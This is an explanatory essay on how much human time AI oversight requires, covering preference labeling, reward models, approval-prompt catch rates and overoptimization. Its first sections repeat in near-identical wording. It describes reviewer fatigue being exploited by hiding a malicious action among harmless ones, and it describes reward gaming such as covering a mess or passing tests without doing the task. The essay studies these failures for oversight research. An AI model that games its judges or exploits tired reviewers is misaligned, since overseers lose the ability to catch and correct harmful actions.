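# How Much Human Attention AI Oversight Needs, and Whether Enough Exists

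## What an oversight budget counts

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of checking what an AI system produces or is about to do, and correcting or stopping it when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for action. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and AI developers rely on it during training and after release.

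Reviewing one output can take a person a few seconds or a few hours, while an AI system can produce new work much faster than anyone can read it. A method's oversight budget is the number of human hours it uses or assumes. A company that asks its engineers to approve every command an AI system runs has an oversight budget, even if nobody has added it up. So does a laboratory that pays contractors to say which of two chatbot answers is better. Whether enough people have the time and skill for this work depends on the size of these budgets, which range from about an hour for one training experiment to years of labor for another.

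### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this difficulty scalable oversight and lists it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It arises when a designer has a way to judge a system's behavior correctly, but it is impractical to use often.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The judgment that matters might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can do that for every attempt the robot makes during training, so the designer rewards it for something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can then earn its reward by covering up the mess instead of cleaning it.

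Amodei and colleagues wrote of a "limited oversight budget" and suggested stretching it by using the true judgment occasionally and an imperfect substitute frequently. As a first experiment, they proposed giving a learning system its reward on a random 10 percent of its attempts, to see whether it could learn nearly as quickly as one that received it every time.

### Where people spend the attention

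Training is the oldest of the four uses of human attention considered here. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more of it. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so people supply judgments instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons, in which a person watches two short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picks the better one. A learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and scoring all of it by hand would take far too much time. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. The reward model can score any stretch of behavior, and the learning system trains on those scores while people make only occasional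 comparisons.

People also watch for harmful actions while a system learns by trial and error. Without prior knowledge, the system can't tell harmful actions from useful ones until it has tried them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check a learning system's actions before they reached the video game it was playing, and replace any that would cause a catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that a system may take too many exploratory actions for a person to check, or take them too fast.

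Some questions are too hard for a person to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which is right. The idea is attractive because the judge does not have to solve the problem, but the judge still has to follow enough of the argument to reach a verdict.

The newest demand on people's attention comes from agents. A plain language model takes in text and returns text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a loop: the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about them, acts, and observes again, possibly for hours. People can oversee an agent beforehand, by answering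 an approval prompt that asks them to allow one action, or afterwards, by reading the finished work. Foster points out that a supervisor may be able to follow a single agent in detail, but with hundreds of agents must choose which ones to look at.

### Hours as a product of three numbers

The same small formula fits all four cases:

H = N × q × t

Here H is human hours, N is the number of decisions or outputs the AI system produces, q is the review share (the fraction of them that a person examines), and t is the average time a person spends on each one they examine.

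Suppose a coding agent takes 1,200 actions in a working day, and an engineer reads one in ten, for 30 seconds each. Reading those 120 actions takes one hour. Reading all 1,200 would take ten hours, which is longer than the working day. Reading one in ten actions from ten such agents would also take ten hours.

The formula gives the wrong result if the units change partway through. An agent's day can reasonably count as 1,200 actions that each take seconds to review, or as one finished program that takes an afternoon, but a review time for whole programs should not be combined with a count of single actions. When two people judge the same item, t is the sum of their times.

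Saunders and colleagues used an early version of the formula, estimating the human time their method needed as the time per label multiplied by the number of observations to label. For the game Pong, that was 0.8 seconds for each of about 20,000 observations, or a little over four hours. The review share was 1 while the person watched, because they saw every frame.

The number of decisions, N, grows with the speed of the systems and with how many are running. The time a person needs per decision has a minimum, which Saunders and colleagues put at a tenth of a second even for a glance at a video game. It rises as the work gets longer and harder to check, and economists have begun to include this increase in models of verification. Designers have the most control over the review share.

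How low the review share can go depends on the system as well as on the designer. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much review different AI agents need to reach the same reliability. Their test case was clinical audit. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gives a verdict with a stated confidence. A rule then determines which verdicts the hospital accepts automatically and which go to a clinician. For each of 16 agent systems, the researchers looked for the rule that sent the fewest verdicts to clinicians while raising the combined reliability of agent and clinician to a target level, then checked it on cases they had held back.

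Two of the systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, with GPT-5.4 right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To qualify at 76 percent reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. That is 96 more reviews per thousand cases for GPT-5.4. If each review took ten minutes (an assumed figure), a hospital using GPT-5.4 would need 16 more hours of clinician time. Review saves effort only to the extent that the rule can pick out the wrong answers, and a system's accuracy alone gives little idea of how well the rule will do that.

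### Amortization

The main way to shrink q is amortization, in which people spend time once to train an automatic judge that can then be used many times. A reward model is one such judge, and so is the classifier that Saunders and colleagues trained on the overseer's decisions. Once the classifier could imitate the overseer well enough, it took over blocking actions for the rest of the training run.

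With amortization, human time no longer rises in step with N. Say people spend five seconds labeling each of 5,000 examples, which takes about seven hours, and the labels are used to train a judge. If the judge scores 500,000 outputs, people have examined the equivalent of 1 percent of them. If it scores 50 million, that share falls to 0.01 percent, but the human time is still seven hours.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats reviewing only some actions by hand as close to unavoidable for very powerful systems. Even if people could judge any single action, judging every action would cost too much during training and even more after release. The paper says a limited amount of careful human review is probably enough to get good behavior on average, but can miss rare, serious failures in unusual situations. A cheaper AI judge can cover far more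 of those situations, serving as a reward model during training and as a monitor after release.

The same document acknowledges that a cheap judge is less accurate than careful human review and usually weaker than the system it oversees. I would add that a system in training tends to find the judge's mistakes rather than encounter them at random, because any behavior the judge wrongly approves of earns reward.

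## What an oversight budget counts

Human oversight of AI is the work of checking what an AI system produces or is about to do, and correcting or stopping it when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate monitoring by one or more people, who intervene when the system's risks call for action. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and AI developers rely on it both during training and after release.

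The oversight budget of a method is the human time, in hours, that the method uses or assumes. Checking one output can take a person a few seconds or a few hours, and an AI system can produce new work much faster than anyone can read it. A company that asks its engineers to approve every command an AI system runs has an oversight budget, even if nobody has added it up. So does a laboratory that pays contractors to say which of two chatbot answers is better. Whether enough people have the time and skill for this work depends on the size of these budgets, which range from about an hour for one training experiment to years of labor for another.

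### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem arises when a designer can judge a system's behavior correctly but lacks the resources to do so often.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designer might want to judge the robot by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking over the result. Nobody can spend a few hours on every attempt the robot makes during training, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. But a robot rewarded for a floor without visible dirt can earn that reward by covering the mess up.

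Amodei and colleagues wrote of a "limited oversight budget" and suggested stretching it by using the true judgment a few times and an imperfect substitute often. As a first experiment, they proposed giving a learning system its reward on a random 10 percent of its attempts to see whether it could learn nearly as quickly as one that received it every time.

### Where people spend the attention

People spend attention on AI systems in four ways: they label training examples, intervene while a system explores, judge arguments, and approve or review the work of agents.

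In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more of it. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so people supply labels, which are judgments of the system's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better, a kind of judgment called a comparison. A learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and scoring all of it by hand would take too much human time. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. The reward model can score any stretch of behavior, and the learning system trains on those scores while people answer only an occasional question.

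An oversight budget counts interventions because a system that learns by trial and error will try harmful actions along with useful ones. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person check a learning system's actions in a video game before they took effect, and replace any that would cause a catastrophe. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that a system may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for a person to check.

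Some questions are too hard for a person to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which is right. The idea is attractive because the judge does not have to solve the problem, but the judge still has to follow enough of the argument to reach a verdict.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents, whereas a plain language model takes in text and returns text. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about them, acts, and observes again, possibly for hours. People can oversee an agent before it acts, by answering an approval prompt that asks them to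 allow one action, or afterwards, by reading the finished work. Foster points out that a supervisor may be able to follow a single agent in detail, but with hundreds of agents must choose which ones to look at.

### Hours as a product of three numbers

The same small formula fits all of these cases:

H = N × q × t

Here H is human hours, N is the number of decisions or outputs the AI system produces, q is the fraction that a person examines (the review share), and t is the average time a person spends on each review.

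Suppose a coding agent takes 1,200 actions in a working day, and an engineer reads one action in ten, for 30 seconds each. The engineer reads 120 actions, which takes one hour. Reading all 1,200 would take ten hours, which is longer than the working day. Reading one action in ten from ten such agents would also take ten hours.

The formula works only if its units are consistent. An agent's day can reasonably count as 1,200 actions that each take seconds to review, or as one finished program that takes an afternoon. But a count of single actions shouldn't be combined with the review time for a whole program. If two people judge the same item, t is the sum of their times.

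Saunders and colleagues used an early version of the formula to estimate the human time their method needed, multiplying the time per label by the number of observations to label. For the game Pong, that meant 0.8 seconds for each of about 20,000 observations, or a little over four hours. The review share was 1 while the person watched, because they saw every frame.

N grows with the speed and number of the systems running. The time per decision has a minimum because people are slow; Saunders and colleagues put it at a tenth of a second even for a glance at a video game. It rises as the work gets longer and harder to check, and economists have begun to include this increase in models of verification. The review share is the factor a designer can control most.

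The lowest workable review share also depends on the AI system. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the share that different agents need to reach the same reliability in clinical audit. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gives a verdict with a stated confidence. A rule then determines which verdicts stand and which go to a clinician. For each of 16 agent systems, the researchers looked for the rule that sent the fewest verdicts to a clinician while bringing agent and clinician together up to a target reliability, and then checked that rule on held-out cases.

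Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate when working alone, answering 72.8 and 72.5 percent of cases correctly. To qualify at 76 percent reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per thousand cases, or 16 more hours of clinician time if each review took ten minutes (an assumed figure, for scale). Review saves effort only to the extent that the rule can pick out the wrong answers, and a system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the rule will do that.

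### Amortization

The main way to shrink q is amortization, in which people spend time once to train an automatic judge that then does the work many times over. Examples include reward models and the classifier that Saunders and colleagues trained on the overseer's decisions. Once that classifier could imitate the overseer well enough, it replaced the overseer and blocked actions for the rest of the training run.

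If people label 5,000 examples at five seconds each, the work takes about seven hours. If the judge they train then scores 500,000 outputs, people have examined the equivalent of 1 percent of them. If it scores 50 million, that share falls to 0.01 percent, but the labeling still takes about seven hours, so human time no longer rises in proportion to the number of outputs.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues for using AI judges to help oversee very powerful systems. Even if people could judge any single action, judging every action would cost too much during training and even more after release. According to the paper, a limited amount of careful human review is probably enough to make a system behave well on average, but it can miss rare, serious failures in unusual situations. A cheaper AI judge can cover far more of those situations, as a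 reward model during training and as a monitor after release.

According to the same document, a judge that needs little human attention will be less accurate than oversight that needs more, and will typically be weaker than the system it oversees. Its mistakes are also likely to become harmful, because training pushes a system toward whatever earns reward, including behavior the judge wrongly approves. A learning system also drifts into situations that the original labels did not cover. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the person back for more labeling when that happens, and each round adds to the budget.

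### Assumed hours, reported hours and attention paid

Published figures about oversight measure different things, and some are assumptions inside a proposal. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work on debate had not analyzed how much work the human judge must do, and they count the bits of a debate that the judge must inspect. They prove that if a circuit of s logic gates can answer a question, a judge can settle a debate about it by inspecting at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads a bit, and it doesn't estimate how long each inspection takes. A person judging a real argument reads whole paragraphs, and a single paragraph can take anywhere from a minute to a morning.

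Other figures come from experiments in which people did the oversight. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five seconds per query. These figures are much firmer, but they are specific to the task and the people in the experiment. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and a legal brief would take longer to review. In the Atari experiments, two of the researchers did the watching themselves, so the four-hour figure comes from unusually motivated overseers.

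Neither kind of figure shows whether the person was paying attention. Measuring that requires the catch rate, the fraction of harmful or wrong items that reviewers stop when they see them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of it. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and one approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Every planted command was shown to a person, so a log of the sessions would have shown a review share of 1. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even with a generous allowance for both, 13.6 percent is far below full protection.

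Statistics about a "human in the loop" can cause the same confusion. In its earlier study of agents, Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of the actions its customers' agents took through tools appeared to involve a person in some way. A person who clicks "approve" without reading counts as involved by that measure. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

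A catch rate also assumes some agreement about what a reviewer should stop. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language-model personas, representing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, label 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but some apparent inattention on borderline actions may be a difference of opinion.

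The share of harmful actions that people stop is the share that reaches them multiplied by the catch rate. Reviewing more actions can lower the catch rate, so it does not always help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents work faster than people can review and repeated requests wear down scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. In Anthropic's test, people stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

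Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to some capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer is 60 percent reliable by the 45th and reaches the floor at the 65th. When an automatic filter sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64 percent of the actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, even though the filter now let some of them pass without review. An attacker can exploit this weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40 percent chance of approval.

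The exact percentages mean little, because Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers, and a model in which people tire will show worse results when they are asked too much. Anthropic's figures suggest that the direction is right, but also that the model overestimates reviewers, since it assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything.

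## Preference labels, from a simulated backflip to chatbots

In 2017, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Six years later, Meta used basically the same method for its Llama 2 chatbots but collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. The number grew because people were comparing longer and more varied outputs, and had to make new comparisons as the models changed.

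### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but can't demonstrate it. A backflip is one example, since few people could steer the robot's joints through one by hand. It is also hard to judge whether any single movement is good when the body is so unfamiliar. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) consider it more natural for such tasks to ask people which of two stretches of behavior they prefer.

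The learning system started out acting at random, and people compared one- to two-second clips of its behavior. Contractors had written instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen," with a short guide for each task. For the one-legged robot, "better" meant movement to the right, with the height of the robot's center as the tiebreaker. People could also call the pair a tie, which the software counted as half a vote for each clip, or click "can't tell," in which case the software discarded the pair.

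The answers train the reward model, which assigns a number to each moment of behavior. A clip's score is the sum of the numbers for its moments. To connect scores to choices, Christiano and colleagues used a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If clip A has a total score of R_A and clip B has a total score of R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

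A clip's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two clips with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent and a lead of three points to 95 percent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident wrong prediction incurs a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. People occasionally press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, and without this assumption such a mistake would change the scores a lot.

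The learning system practices using the current reward model while people compare clips of its recent behavior, and their answers keep changing the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to ask only useful questions. They trained three reward models on different random samples of people's answers, drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If all three models already predict the same choice, a person's answer probably adds little. But the rule was unreliable, and on some tasks the system learned better from randomly chosen pairs.

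### Why a few hours were enough

On eight standard tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons produced results close to those of a system that received the true reward. Atari games were harder, and results varied across the seven tested, each of which took 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the system outperformed one trained on the game's own score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On many of the games, the system did about as well with 40 percent fewer comparisons when an error-free simulated judge replaced the people.

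Each answer took three to five seconds, so the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves.

An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of the run. That fits the researchers' statement that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions. Comparing the whole run in pairs of clips would have taken a million comparisons, or about 1,100 hours at four seconds each. The reward model reduced this to roughly five hours.

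Short clips mattered as much as the reward model. If people had watched two one-minute clips for each comparison, 5,500 comparisons would have taken more than 180 hours. But clips can also be too short, because people needed some time to work out what was going on however brief the clip was. For longer clips, judging time rose in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

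"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that five hours of labeling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. Because the two costs were already comparable, the paper concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. That conclusion depended on using tasks that almost anyone could judge from two seconds of video.

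### From video clips to pages of text

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to writing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, about 72 times as many as the backflip needed, and they reported that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours." If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took at least 110 seconds on average, at least 25 times as long as comparing a pair of video clips.

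Stiennon and colleagues had labelers read two summaries of a post and write down what they took each to mean before seeing the post itself. This brought out ambiguities that labelers might have missed after reading the original. Labelers then read the post and rated their preference between the summaries on a nine-point scale. The researchers recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, paid them by the hour, trained them, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They took these steps because in an earlier project the labelers and researchers had judged quality differently, and the model had learned to write summaries that only the labelers liked.

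Even with training, people often disagreed. On a subset of pairs that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent where enough people had judged the same pair. But it tripled the work, so the team usually collected one label per pair.

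*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up project, recorded the time more precisely. A labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Writing a summary took 4 minutes on top of the reading. Asking for three comparisons per passage spread the reading time over all three, which reduced the total from 4 minutes to about 2.3 minutes per comparison.

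OpenAI was similarly sparing with human labor when it trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own answers. The ranking data covered 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers to each. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the data contain between 198,000 and about 1.2 million comparisons.

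Those comparisons are not independent, because someone who ranks answer A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the reward model overfit, memorizing the examples instead of learning a general pattern. A count of comparisons can therefore overstate how many judgments people made, so the 33,000 rankings are the better basis for estimating hours.

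The labeling had a large effect. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Meta's project was even larger. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety. The conversations also got longer, from an average of 547 tokens (pieces of words) per example in the first batch to 1,008 in the last.

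If each comparison took two minutes, close to the minimum implied by the Reddit project, the full set would have taken about 47,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 24 people. The last batch alone would have needed about 200 people working a 40-hour week. Two minutes is an assumption, and may be low for an annotator who also has to write the prompt.

### Replacing the labelers

By the end of 2022, researchers at Anthropic were already testing how much of this work a model could do. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. They instead wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution.

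The researchers started with a model trained on people's comparisons to be helpful, but not trained to be harmless. They gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. After each answer, their software prompted the model to criticize the answer according to one of the principles and then rewrite it. They repeated the criticism and rewriting several times with principles drawn at random, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

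The next stage resembled ordinary preference training, except that a model made the comparisons. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a second model picked the one that better followed a principle, in a multiple-choice format. Bai and colleagues mixed these comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used that reward model to train the chatbot. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on human harmfulness labels.

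People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons and the provocative prompts, and they judged the finished chatbots. But for harmlessness, Bai and colleagues replaced the tens of thousands of human labels typically needed with about ten sentences of principles. They could also change the goal by editing a sentence instead of collecting new labels. They admitted they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought a wider group of people should rework them.

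AI feedback soon produced datasets as large as the biggest human ones. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a public collection of roughly a million AI-generated preferences, alongside a human collection of 20,000 comparisons. When a model does the labeling, each additional comparison takes some computing and almost no human time.

Written rubrics apply the same idea to narrower tasks than a constitution, which covers every answer a chatbot gives. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular kind of question should contain, and a model checks each answer against the list. People spend their time writing the rubric, and can reuse it for any number of answers.

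For some tasks, a simple program can do the judging instead of a person or a model. It can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and turn the result into a reward. The review share is then close to zero, but people still have to write the problems and tests, and a system may learn to pass the tests without doing what they were meant to check. When checking the final answer isn't enough, developers may need people to label the steps of a mathematical argument or experts to grade long pieces of work, which costs far more per judgment.

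Developers still used human comparisons after these methods arrived. For questions about images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annotators who rated pairs of answers on a seven-point scale and could correct the better answer by hand. Every week, Meta changed the pool of models that wrote the answers. It also made pairs by having a language model insert a small error, such as the wrong object or a mistake in a calculation, into a good answer. Nobody has to judge these pairs, because the developer already knows which answer is worse.

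That account gives the rating scale and the schedule, but no total to compare with the 1.4 million of the year before. Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that preference labels often remain private. When *Decoding Alignment* (2025) surveyed what developers disclose about their data, it still relied on a 2022 paper to describe how Anthropic filtered human comparisons. Anthropic had dropped ties and the weakest preferences before training, so it trained on fewer comparisons than people had judged. Without knowing the totals or how much a developer discards, outsiders can't work out how many hours of human comparison go into a current model.

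### How far a fixed set of labels goes

The case for a small budget is that the effort of labeling is spread over many later uses of the reward model. There is also good evidence that additional labels help less and less. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

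But a reward model that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still fail in training, because training favors outputs that the reward model overrates. If a chatbot writes four answers, the one the reward model scores highest is probably good. If it writes 10,000, the highest-scoring answer is much more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. This problem is called overoptimization.

Stiennon and colleagues showed this with human judges. They trained several summarizers against the same reward model, some much more heavily than others, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

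Measuring this carefully would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of people. They treated its scores as the truth, had it label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized against the smaller models. This let them track the true score at every stage without paying anyone to judge.

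They measured how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point with a quantity called KL divergence, which is zero if the model's outputs haven't changed and grows as they become less like the original ones. Writing d for the square root of that quantity, they found that when the reward model picks the best of n answers, the true score follows

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The true score peaks at d = α / (2β). At d = α / β the gain is gone, and beyond that point the selected answers are worse than the model's answers before optimization. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell.

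More labels made the peak higher and the exploitation weaker. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The backflip needed only 900, so the minimum probably depends on the task. A robot's movements are much less varied than the instructions people give a chatbot.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern with these methods, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits those results well.

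Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given number of labels can support. They proved that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

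The part of the proof about labels is fairly intuitive. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If nobody has compared an answer with anything, the data provide no evidence that it is better than average. So training can at most find the best answer in the data. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, roughly with the square root of that number's logarithm.

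The simplified model assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, but real reward models generalize across answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on real reward models, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best achievable quality, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

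On the fitted curve, about half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels comes by 10,000. A few thousand labels may be enough for a developer who wants a modest improvement and stops optimizing early. But the amount of optimization that labels can safely support grows only with the logarithm of their number, so doubling it means squaring the number of labels. A developer with 10,000 labels would need 100 million. At two minutes each, labeling time would rise from about 330 hours to 3.3 million, and the resulting gain would be at most about 40 percent larger.

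### Keeping the labels fresh

To limit overoptimization, Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the chatbot's outputs became less like those of the original model. The penalty requires no human time. But Gao and colleagues found that, in their experiments, it had much the same effect as ending training early. It kept the chatbot away from the reward model's errors without correcting them, and it also prevented any improvement that required moving further from the original model.

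Fresh labels can correct the errors. Christiano and colleagues saw the need for them in 2017, when they tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. The early clips had shown people only part of what the game required. In their main experiments, the researchers collected labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate.

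Meta's researchers had the same experience with chatbots. They warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the chatbot writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so they collected new comparisons of the latest version's answers before each round of training. Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models, the first on about 10,800 labels and the last on nearly 65,000.

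Labeling 50,000 comparisons for a reward model at two minutes each takes people about 1,700 hours. Collecting a new set of that size for each of ten rounds would take about 17,000 hours. In practice, developers keep the old labels and may need fewer new ones each round. But Meta's batches grew almost every week, and its reward models were still improving when collection ended.

The labels also get harder to make. As Llama 2 improved, annotators saw more and more pairs in which one answer was only negligibly better or they were unsure which was better. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice on 80.7 percent of helpfulness pairs with a significant difference but on only 54.7 percent of the closest ones, barely better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 80 percent of the easiest pairs and about 65 percent of the hardest, in which both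 summaries came from the same trained model. An hour of labeling therefore provides less information about a good model than about a poor one, at a stage when further progress depends on small differences.

AI feedback can keep the labels current. A model can label each training round's outputs as soon as they exist, without anyone recruiting or training more people. If labels require only computing, collecting more may be worthwhile even when returns diminish steeply. This answers much of the objection about hours, and it is a large part of why Bai and colleagues wanted to automate the work.

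Refreshing the labels doesn't fully answer the objection about errors. When a model supplies the new labels, the reward model gets closer to that model's judgments, which may differ from what people want. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues can't show this gap, because both define the labeling model's judgments as correct. In real training the labeling model also makes mistakes, and each refresh gives the chatbot another chance to learn what that model gets wrong.

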